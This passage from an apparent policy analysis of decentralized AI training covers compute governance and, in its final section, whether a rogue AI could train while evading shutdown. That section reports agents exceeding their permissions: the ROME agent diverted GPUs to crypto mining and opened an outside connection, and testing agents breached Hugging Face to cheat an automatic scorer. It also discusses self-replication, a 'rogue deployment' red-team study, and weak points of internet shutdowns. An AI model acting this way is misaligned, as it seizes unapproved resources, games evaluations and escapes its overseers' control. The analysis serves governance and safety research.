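The totals above exclude gaming hardware because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only chips made specifically for AI in data centers. Gaming cards can also train models, and an authority could not realistically disconnect millions of homes. One way to judge their potential is to estimate how many a large run would need.

Take Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about a sixth of an H100's rated speed. For a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days:

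- Matching 390,000 H100-equivalents takes about 2.3 million cards that run all the time.
- If owners lend them for eight hours a day, it takes 7 million.
- If the network is 63% as efficient as an ordinary server, as in Pluralis's largest run, it takes about 11 million.

This leaves out any loss of quality from training in so many places, and any cards that drop out unexpectedly. At any moment, 3.7 million of the cards would be running at up to 450 watts each, for a total of 1.7 gigawatts. That is about five times what Colossus 2 would use for the same computing power. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owners would pay around $600 million for electricity.

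Many cards have too little memory to help train the largest models. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 24-gigabyte card such as the RTX 4090 can hold 2 billion parameters in training, and cards with 8 or 12 gigabytes hold fewer. Covenant-72B has 80 layers of about 0.9 billion parameters each, so an RTX 4090 could hold two of them and a chain of 40 cards could hold the whole model. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers that average 11 billion parameters, so a single layer would fill five or six of these cards. Giving each home a few complete layers, as Pluralis does, therefore no longer works. The experts within a layer would have to be split among homes, which would have to exchange data at every such layer.

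Home cards' limited uptime is easier to deal with than their slow uploads and small memory. If each of 40 cards is online half the time, the chance that all are online together is about one in a trillion, so several cards need to hold each part of the model. With thousands of cards per part, some would nearly always be online, and Epoch AI considers unreliable machines a problem that good engineering can solve. Home cards could perhaps train models of tens of billions of parameters if enough owners took part, but they could not realistically replace a data center for training the largest models.

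### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To estimate how much hardware people could pool, Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks. The first is Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). That is over 40 times Covenant-72B's total and, according to Epoch AI, similar in scale to the runs that produced GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Colossus 2, running at 30% of its rated speed, could do the same work in about seven hours.

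The analogy is weak because Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate pieces of a simulation. Their computers didn't have to hold a large model or merge their results every few minutes. If training on 10,000 machines needs six times the compute, as a naive extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10^24. The calculation also assumes that the peak rate lasted for 100 days.

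The figure may also be too low. Folding@home mostly uses 32-bit arithmetic, and home graphics cards have become faster since its peak in 2020, so the same number of volunteers could contribute more today. An RTX 4090 performs up to about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 29,000 of them would match that peak on paper. Even the most successful volunteer project is therefore far short of the 11 million cards in the calculation above.

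The second network is Bitcoin, whose participants, called miners, earn bitcoins by competing to solve calculations. Using costs that the mining company Iris Energy reported in 2024, Epoch AI estimates that mining equipment and its power supply cost $30 million per exahash per second (10^18 attempts per second). The whole network runs at about 943 exahashes per second, so replacing it would cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The plan for 23 sites implies a price of $24 billion per gigawatt, so the same money would buy an AI data center of a little over a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that such a site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

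This comparison is about money rather than usable hardware, because mining chips can perform only Bitcoin's calculation and can't be used for training. It shows that independent investors will spend tens of billions of dollars if a network pays them automatically. Bitcoin can pay miners automatically because anyone can check their answers almost instantly. Checking a contribution to a training run is much harder, as Covenant-72B's elaborate scoring system shows, and a half-trained model earns no money.

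Mining also tends to move into large facilities with cheap power. The mining network draws about 14 gigawatts at the efficiency that Iris Energy assumes. The facilities' power connections would be more useful for AI than their mining chips, but an industrial mining site is about as easy to find as a data center.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that today's decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute. The range depends heavily on the speed assumed for today's networks. Folding@home's peak is less than three times the speed Epoch AI gives for Covenant AI's network, but about 35 times the speed implied by the Covenant-72B paper. The 35-fold gap fits the lower end of the growth forecast.

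Epoch AI also says there is room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. At the 20-fold annual growth it reports, compute would increase 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in just under three years. Growth of about fivefold a year, the rate between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, fits the three-to-six-year estimate better, because the same increases would take 2.4 and 5.3 years. Reaching the upper end would also require contributors to spend about as much on new AI hardware as Bitcoin miners have spent on theirs, and most of the AI hardware would have to go into data centers.

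## What can still be cut off or controlled

A training run spread over many sites does not depend on any single building, but every such run so far has still relied on shared services, accounts and suppliers. An authority could act against these instead of the sites. Whether that would stop the run depends on how quickly its operators could replace what they lost.

### What three runs depended on

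| The run needs | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Google's Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to merge updates | Servers average directly with one another | Each participant averages the selected updates | Synchronizer |
| A record of who is taking part | One master database | Validator and Bittensor blockchain | Pathways, Google's control software |
| Storage | Servers copy the model from one another | Cloudflare | Google's own systems |
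| Connections | Internet, through a private Tailscale network | Internet | Google's data-center network |
| Chips | Servers with 8 H100s | Servers with at least 8 B200s | Google's TPUs |

INTELLECT-1 had a central directory but no synchronizer. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that each server sent a signal to a master database every two seconds, and the system dropped any server that sent none for six seconds. The servers needed this record to determine which servers to include in the average. A directory holds very little data, so Prime Intellect could probably have set up a new one within hours.

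The servers reached one another through a private network from the company Tailscale, because the averaging software required one. Tailscale could have interrupted the exchanges by closing the account, but this service was also replaceable. Jaghouar and colleagues thought software that worked over ordinary internet addresses would have been faster.

Losing the servers themselves would have done more damage. The run used at most 14 at a time, in up to eight data centers, so an authority with a list of them would have had few operators to contact. When 4 of 12 servers dropped out at the same time, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy. Many contributors to such projects rent their servers, and a cloud company can remove those by closing an account.

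Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage accounts with Cloudflare. Lidin and colleagues chose this design partly so that participants wouldn't need direct connections to one another, but it also meant that Cloudflare could have interrupted the whole run. Each update takes up about 2 gigabytes, so the 20 updates in a round need only about 40 gigabytes of storage. Many other companies could have provided that, and moving to one of them would probably have taken days.

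The payments that attract contributors are harder to replace. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre" and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending rewards for Covenant AI's projects. Steeves denied having the power to do this, but didn't respond to Dare's claim that Steeves effectively controls the three-person group that approves network upgrades. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, so a network's claim to be decentralized is weak evidence that nobody can cut off its payments.

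*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google system that copes well with technical failures. Each replica has its own part of the synchronizer and its own Pathways program, so no single program has to direct them all. However, Google owns the sites, the network and the control software. An authority could order Google to stop, so it wouldn't need to find a weak component.

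Some connections are much easier to replace than others. A site that needs only a business internet connection can often buy one from another provider, while building a private fiber network with new cables takes years of permits and digging. Operators may not have to dig everywhere, though, since Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States has vast amounts of unused "dark fibre" already in the ground.

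New chips are the hardest resource for AI developers to replace. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists the chip supply chain among their main remaining advantages. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the machines that print the circuits. Cutting off this supply wouldn't stop a training run already under way, which could finish on the chips it has. But a developer without access to new chips would fall behind quickly, because by the estimate given earlier, more than half of all AI chips sold by September 2026 had been sold that year.

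### What a run without a center would need

In a fully peer-to-peer run, the participants' machines would find one another, share out the work, merge the updates and check the results without a central server or organization. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, lists five technical conditions for large-scale training by volunteers and says that no system at the time met them all. Three later or contemporary runs don't either:

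| Condition | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works over ordinary internet links | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can train a model too large for any one participant | No | No | Yes |
| Participants can leave at any time | A few at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Withstands sabotage without a central server | No, only approved contributors | No, relies on a validator | No, relies on Pluralis's machines |
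| Accepts very different machines | No | Partly | Yes |

Merging without a center is possible in principle. In gossip algorithms, each replica averages its parameters with those of one or a few others, then repeats this with different ones. Suppose four replicas have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the same parameter. If they average in pairs, they get 2, 2, 6 and 6. If each replica with a 2 then averages with one that has a 6, all four reach 4, the overall average. With well-chosen pairs, 1,024 replicas could do this in ten rounds, since 2^10 = 1,024. In practice the replicas also train between rounds, so they never agree completely.

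The exchange is harder to compress when replicas have different parameters. In DiLoCo, all replicas start a round with the same parameters, so each needs to send only its changes. Suppose instead that one replica has moved a parameter from 1.00 to 0.90, while another has it at 1.20. If the second replica applies the first one's change of −0.10, it gets 1.10 rather than 0.90. Sending the whole model avoids this but takes much more bandwidth. *SPICE* (2026) proposes sending only some of the parameter values, while keeping track of what has been left out. This could remove the need for a synchronizer, but a run would still need a way to choose partners and check their work.

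Checking participants' work is probably the harder problem. If updates are simply averaged, one participant can ruin the result by sending an enormous one. Covenant-72B reduced this risk by rescaling updates according to their median size, but a validator still chose which updates to use. Long cites a mathematical defence that needs no central server and works with up to about 9% malicious participants, but it doesn't extend to models split among participants' machines.

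Paid participants may also fake their work. Ideally, they would attach a short proof that they had done the computation. Long says that no practical way to produce such a proof exists for large models, partly because chips round numbers slightly differently and add them in different orders. As a result, two machines that both do the work correctly can get different answers from the same data.

Alternatively, the system can require a deposit from each participant and check only some of their work. Suppose a piece of work costs $8 to do and earns $10, so an honest participant makes $2. If the system checks 5% of the work and keeps the deposit S of anyone it catches cheating, a cheat earns 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × S on average. This is less than the honest participant makes only if S is above $150, or 15 times the payment. More frequent checks would allow a smaller deposit but use more computing.

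The system must also detect when machines leave. In tests by Avraham and colleagues with a model of about 1 billion parameters, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the system had removed the missing ones from its list. Their paper presents Agora as a system in which no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. Pluralis-8B didn't fit that description because the company ran it itself. Pluralis-13B came closer because it had no central trainers.

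No published run of this size has worked without a central service or organizer. Software could eventually solve most of the technical problems, but someone would still have to write updates and persuade participants to install them.

### Finding a run and stopping it

To shut down a training run, an authority must both know about it and have the power to stop it, and it may have only one of these. Covenant-72B was easy to find because it invited strangers to join and kept its records on a public blockchain. A run that depends on open recruitment can hardly stay secret, but its participants may be in many countries, and an order in one country doesn't bind those in the others. A run that a single company conducts at unregistered sites is harder to find, but one order can stop all of it once the authority learns of it.

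Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken both powers. They suggest that cloud companies could look for related jobs by comparing how much data each group of machines exchanges, and with which internet addresses. This would be difficult if the companies don't share information, because each sees only its own part of the run.

Software can already recognize AI training fairly well from a computer's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. But that was in a cooperative setting, and accuracy falls when the training is spread over several cloud companies. Even at 95% accuracy, most alarms can be false if the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are the kind an inspector is looking for, and the software is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495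 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its alarms would be right.

Electricity use reveals large sites, but Ansari notes that it can't show whether a site is training AI or, say, running a climate simulation. Inspectors would need other evidence as well.

Long argues that a decentralized run is hard to stop because all participants would have to withdraw their machines within a short time, even though they may be earning money from the model. This is a fair description of stopping a finished model that runs on a network, since a few machines may be enough to keep it going, but it overstates what it would take to stop training. If 90% of the computing power left, the remaining machines would need about ten times as long to finish the training, and a large run could become pointless well before the last participant left.

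### Rules written for large clusters

Several kinds of rules are supposed to bring large training runs to a government's attention, and multi-site training affects each of them differently.

Training thresholds count the total computation that goes into a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Spreading the chips out doesn't change the total, so these duties still apply. Enforcement is difficult because the EU relies on developers to report the figure and, according to Ansari, has no independent technical way to verify it.

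Cluster registration depends on how much computing hardware is in one place, so the 2023 US rule, since revoked, could have missed many sites connected by slow links, however much computing power they had in total.

No public internet run has come close to the thresholds in these rules. Covenant-72B's servers together had less than 1% of the American rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, so they would not have required registration even in one building. The run's total computation was about a twentieth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would have taken about four and a half years to reach at the run's average speed.

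"Know your customer" rules would require cloud companies to find out who is using large amounts of computing power. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that a rule with a limit for each facility in effect shows people how to avoid it. He thinks the leading AI companies are unlikely to do so but worries about other actors. A rule that added up each customer's use across cloud companies would work better, but the companies would have to share a lot of information.

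Ball's main objection to thresholds is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed limit covers more and more small companies. If the government raises the limit to spare them, it may miss capable models, because developers also learn to do more with the same computing power. This objection has little to do with where the chips are. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 tried to deal with falling prices by combining a limit of 10^26 FLOP with a training-cost limit of $100 million.

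Barnett cites studies of this progress in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. In three years, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^24 at the slow rate, or about 5 × 10^20 at the fast rate, few enough for a single server to perform. The fast rate probably can't last that long, but even the slow one would bring the training computation below the EU threshold without decentralized training.

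Electricity rules can also restrict large sites, although their purpose is to protect the grid. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, sets a standard threshold of 75 megawatts for large users. New users above it must be able to cut their consumption when the grid operator has to shed load in an emergency. This duty doesn't depend on what the chips are computing, so it gives the state no general power to stop AI training. A site with its own generators may also be able to keep running after it disconnects from the grid.

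Every site in Epoch AI's 23-site plan would be above 75 megawatts, while the proposed 25-megawatt sites would be below it. A rule with that threshold therefore provides equipment and procedures for disconnecting big campuses but doesn't help much with small sites.

### Whether decentralization reduces the risk

Long thinks decentralized training would make advanced AI safer overall. He works for Pluralis, which develops this kind of training and, according to Kryś and colleagues, had raised $7.6 million by mid-2025. His job is a reason to examine his argument carefully, though he also calls the lack of an off switch the most significant long-term risk of decentralized training.

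He argues that companies and countries would have less reason to race if they could share ownership of a model larger than any of them could train alone. Outsiders would know the training data and methods, which would make hidden flaws easier to find. Because the network would never release the complete model, nobody could take a copy and remove its safeguards. Participants would have to agree on changes.

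The argument about racing depends on networks gathering far more computing power than companies. Long compares the roughly 17 gigawatts that Bitcoin miners used in 2022 with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, a ratio of about 70. But Colossus 2 alone now has over 1.2 gigawatts for its computing hardware, which reduces the ratio to about 14, and mining chips can't train AI models anyway.

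Public data and methods would be an advantage over the secrecy of most large companies. The protection against copying is less certain, because it requires that nobody can assemble the whole model, and Pluralis could assemble Pluralis-8B. Shared control protects the public only if most participants want the safeguards.

Checks that reject bad work let strangers train a model together safely, but they would also make a dangerous run harder to stop. Long suggests that outsiders could halt such a run by joining it and deliberately contributing bad updates, though they would lose their deposits. This would become less effective as the network got better at rejecting bad work. With nearly perfect checks, he says, physically disrupting the communication infrastructure might be the only option left.

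### Proposed responses

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed international limits on AI development. He describes a system in which governments would ban training above a certain amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the limits easier to get around, including work on distributed training. Existing models that aren't catastrophically dangerous could keep running.

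Distributed training would force governments to monitor smaller sites as well. Barnett suggests several ways to do this:

- **Memory limits** would cap the total memory of unmonitored clusters. This targets a real weakness of DiLoCo, because each site has to hold the whole model. The limit would be less effective if splitting large models between sites became practical.
- **Chip registries** would record who owns AI chips and where they are. New chips could also report their own location and refuse to work if someone disabled the report. Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead.
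- **Inspections** could include permanent inspectors at AI companies, as at American nuclear plants, and regular interviews with researchers. Countries could check one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do for nuclear weapons.
- **Whistleblower protection** would help employees report a hidden project. It doesn't depend on the size or location of the sites, but it does require that someone involved is willing to speak.

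Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, although Barnett admits that competent adversaries might avoid detection. MIRI's simulation study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggests that training above legal thresholds on small sites is feasible at extra cost. It recommends similar measures, along with forensic accounting.

Kryś and colleagues also expect controls on chips to remain useful, since training a model still takes as much computing as before. They suggest extending export controls to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of chips' memory. Such controls can slow the spread of hardware, but Ansari notes that they don't let anyone check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale.

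Chips that measure their own use might fill this gap, but not soon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide enough deployment. If work had started in April 2026, when he published his paper, enough of these chips would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034, and older chips would still lack the feature.

All these measures become more intrusive as the regulated sites get smaller. A rule for campuses affects a few dozen companies, while a rule for single servers would also affect universities, hospitals and small businesses. Ball fears that attempts at strict control would drive AI development underground, and would prefer that governments build institutions that can cope with widely available AI. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall, but say intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized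 models stay far behind the best ones and society develops good enough defences.

Barnett thinks waiting is dangerous because some changes can't be undone. Governments can close a site, but they have no reliable way to prove that every copy of a trained model is gone. He also doubts that anyone will recognize the point of no return in advance.

The decentralized training runs so far don't justify monitoring every small server, since even the largest used a small fraction of the computation at which current thresholds apply. The case for tracking new AI chips is stronger, because tracking would affect far fewer people and would be useful against both large and small sites. It would also take years to set up, so a government that waited for a large decentralized run before starting would probably be too late to use tracking against that run.

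## Whether a rogue AI could train without large data centers

Controls on training depend on someone receiving and obeying an order. A rogue AI acts outside the control of both its developers and the authorities, so cutting off its machines may be the only option. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, warns that a system able to copy itself could spread around the world and resist shutdown "while continuously improving its capabilities". Copying a model takes few machines, but training a better one has so far taken thousands of chips on a fast network. Training across multiple sites might seem to remove this obstacle.

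It would save a rogue AI from a cut-off only if five premises hold:

1. The AI needs to train, and not merely run.
2. It can obtain enough chips outside the sites that authorities would cut off.
3. Those chips can stay connected.
4. The training run finishes in time to matter.
5. The result makes up for the computing power that the AI's opponents keep.

### Training or merely running

A rogue AI that runs without further training keeps roughly the abilities it escaped with while its opponents' models improve, so it has a reason to train. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a feedback loop in which more computing power makes a rogue agent more capable.

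Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He puts the largest open models at about 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so 10,000 H100s could hold about 770 copies. A rogue AI could put these copies to work immediately, whereas a training run would tie up the same chips for months and might fail. Barnett points out that extra chips are also useful without training, because models can become more capable by working longer on a problem, and a model able to automate AI research could find better algorithms.

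Training a successor is also risky for the AI itself. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post that builds on an argument by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, points out that the AI would have to make sure its successor shared its goals. Human developers haven't solved this problem, and the AI would have to solve it in secret. In the post's scenario, the AI decides that training a successor is too dangerous and flees instead. The risk is smaller if the AI only trains its own parameters a little further, though even that could change its goals.

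A rogue AI could well choose not to train. If it did, multi-site training would make no difference to its survival, and closing the large training sites would not stop it, because its copies could run elsewhere.

### Getting enough chips

Enough chips exist, since 10,000 H100-equivalents are only about 0.02% of the estimated world total. However, chip owners generally notice when someone uses their chips without permission or stops paying for them.

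The best-known analysis of how an AI might get around this is the "rogue replication" threat model, published in November 2024 by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. Barnett cites METR's work for the idea of an AI that acquires computing power, copies itself to new servers and adapts to attempts to shut it down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites the threat model as a scenario in which the copies also coordinate over the internet. The threat model only partly supports the second premise, because each copy can do useful work on whatever machine it finds, but a large training run needs thousands of chips at the same time.

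Evidence on whether AI systems can do even the first part has changed quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing a cloud company's identity checks. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported experiments in which models did replicate, including in a chain across distant locations. The paper adds that the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware, which would make them harder to spread. In June, *Signals in the Noise* still described fully autonomous replication as out of reach with publicly available techniques, but it relied on a 2025 assessment.

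According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete about half of tasks that take 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's estimate that this length doubles every four months. If that rate has held since GPT-5's release, the length reached about 26 hours by October 2026 and would reach 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, about seven months later. This is only an extrapolation, but it means any claim about what agents can't do may soon be out of date.

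METR has since worked with several leading developers to study what new models could get away with inside the companies that build them. According to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester in the study spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was an evil version of its model Claude and looking for ways to start a "rogue deployment" without getting caught.

An AI that got this far would already have access to thousands of chips on a fast network, so it wouldn't need multi-site training. Cutting off the data center would stop the training run, as the chokepoint argument predicts, provided someone noticed the run. For an AI that wants to train a large model, this route seems more practical than assembling thousands of chips from strangers.

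### What agents did with computing power in 2026

The closest case to an AI taking chips for itself involved an experimental agent called ROME. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that the agent diverted some of its developers' chips from training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either. The developers found out because Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged unusual traffic, and they described the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

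In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. The incident is relevant because a rogue training run would also require large numbers of agents to coordinate without permission, although these agents were seeking information rather than chips.

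Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that hackers linked to China broke into companies' cloud systems and used the computing power there to run AI. Humans directed these operations, which ran AI but did not train it.

As of early October 2026, no publicly reported case seems to have involved an AI agent gathering computing power to train a model. Companies may have missed such a case or kept it quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence about what agents could do.

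### Keeping the chips connected

Low-bandwidth methods are the strongest support for the third premise because they work over ordinary internet connections and tolerate some lost updates. Switching off the internet everywhere would also be extremely hard.

Vermeer examined this possibility for RAND, an American research organization. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened a catastrophe. He then asked what the United States could do quickly and on its own, and considered three ways to shut down the internet:

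- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
- **Names.** Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators are American. If the servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the directory expired. An AI could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
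- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still move over satellites, private cables and smaller exchanges.

Vermeer concludes that even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet. The shutdown would also do enormous damage to finance, public safety and other essential services.

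However, a training run is easier to disrupt than a population of copies, because its sites have to keep exchanging updates for months, while a copy can survive without any connection. If 625 sites exchanged updates the way Covenant-72B's participants did, each would have to download about 1.25 terabytes per round, which would take over five hours at 500 megabits per second. Merging the updates on a central server would avoid this but give authorities a target. Slowing the internet down might therefore ruin a training run even if it did little to stop copies from spreading.

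Authorities could also act against only some machines. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, because he was looking for options with global reach. He thinks local measures would probably be better where authorities know the targets.

The same problem makes his most extreme option, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a poor way to stop scattered training. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would protect many of the chips, since metal walls without windows weaken the pulse about tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Authorities would have to cripple whole countries in the hope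 of hitting chips they couldn't locate, and if they could locate them, they could cut the power instead with much less damage.

### A hundred days on 10,000 chips

Suppose, though, that a rogue AI somehow obtained 10,000 scattered H100-equivalents and kept them connected for 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilization, the total would be:

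10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

With 8-bit numbers, the total would be up to twice as high. The largest published estimate for any model's training is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The rogue run would use about a nineteenth as much computation, before accounting for any efficiency lost by training at many sites.

That loss is uncertain. Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of 1.5 times for eight sites and 6 times for 10,000. The simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts efficiency at 80% for two sites and 15% for 625 sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents in total. The 15% figure is a penalty of 6.6 times, close to Epoch AI's figure for 10,000 sites.

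The simulation also accounts for limited memory. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the run trains a smaller model on more text than is efficient. In the 625-site case, this cuts the remaining value to about a third, which raises the total penalty to about 20 times. But the simulation allows up to two years for training. A 100-day run would train on much less excess text, so 20 times is a pessimistic figure for a run of that length.

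The AI would probably also lose sites during training. The table shows the useful computation in units of 10^24 FLOP, assuming the AI never replaces them.

| Multi-site penalty | No sites lost | 1% of remaining sites lost per day | 5% of remaining sites lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 times | 17 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 6 times | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.86 |
| 20 times | 1.3 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

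In these units, Grok 4 took about 500. With a sixfold penalty and a 1% daily loss, the rogue run would do 2.7, about 1/185 of Grok 4's total. That is slightly less than the 3.3 that DeepSeek used for V3, a 2024 model that anyone can download. The run would exceed the 21 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 only if there were no penalty and no losses.

A daily loss of 1% sounds small, but after 100 days only 37% of the sites would remain. At 5% a day, fewer than 1% would. Authorities who kept finding sites at even a modest rate could therefore do a lot of damage without ever finding them all. (The table holds the penalty fixed, although it would shrink somewhat as sites disappeared.)

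To match Grok 4's training computation in 100 days, the AI would need about 190,000 H100-equivalents with no penalty and about 1.2 million with a sixfold penalty. With only 10,000, the same computation would take more than five years with no penalty and about 32 years with the sixfold one. Other developers' training runs would keep growing during that time. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, the computation used in the largest runs rises by more than half every 100 days.

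The strongest reason to think a rogue AI could train without large data centers is that, if it has its own parameters, it doesn't have to start from scratch. It already has the benefit of its developer's training, and it could improve itself further with reinforcement learning, which is much easier to spread over distant machines than pretraining is. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days would provide 24 million chip-hours, over 30 times what Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3. This makes the fourth premise far more plausible for further training than for training a new frontier model. But the machines that update the model still need enough well-connected chips to hold all of it, and INTELLECT-2, the closest public example, barely improved on the model it started from.

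Better algorithms could also make up for missing chips. Closing a 185-fold gap would take between 15 months and almost five years at the rates of progress Barnett cites, which range from 3- to 60-fold a year. The AI would have to make this progress on its own and keep it secret, since its opponents could use any published improvement too. A system much better at AI research than any human team might manage this, in which case comparing FLOP would be a poor way to judge who was ahead.

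### The computing power its opponents keep

A rogue AI that trained successfully would still face people with far more chips. At the same utilization, the Colossus 2 data center could perform the whole 100-day computation in about 16 hours. If scattering the run makes it six times less efficient, Colossus 2 could match the useful part in less than three hours.

Vermeer's third option depends on this advantage. He considers two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the resources a rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and remove it. Both ideas are speculative. The restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without them it could become a second rogue AI. But it could use entire data centers, while its target might have to gather computing power from many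 different devices. Vermeer thinks this could be enough to make up for the restrictions, if capability depends on the amount of computing power.

Having more computing power than a rogue AI doesn't guarantee a successful defence against it. The AI might do great harm without matching its opponents' models, for instance by attacking unsecured systems. Its opponents also have to notice the threat, agree on a response and trust the AI they use against it. The fifth premise is therefore a reasonable test of whether a rogue AI could win a race to build better models, but it is too demanding as a test of whether a rogue AI is dangerous.

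The advantage also depends on which data centers the authorities close. If they shut them all down to be safe, they would lose much more computing power than a rogue AI using 10,000 chips elsewhere would lose. Closing only the data centers the AI uses would avoid this, but the authorities would need to know where it is running.

Multi-site training also helps the largest AI companies. Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to adopt any decentralized training method that is better than their own, and to keep their lead because they have more chips. The five largest data centers have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly 485 times as many as the rogue AI in the example. By Epoch AI's rule, the penalty for spreading a run across these data centers would be about 1.4 times, compared with 6 for the rogue AI, so together they could do about 2,000 times as much useful work. However, their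 owners and users are competitors and would have to agree to pool them.

Decentralized training also protects legitimate developers against attacks and outages. If a rogue AI, a storm or a foreign military disabled two of a company's eight sites, a run with Decoupled DiLoCo could continue at about three quarters of its speed, and the company could keep training the models it needed for its defence.

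This resilience would be a disadvantage if the rogue AI were inside the company's own systems. An AI that gained control of a run across eight sites could keep training after the company switched off seven of them. The company would have to stop all eight without relying on software the AI controlled.
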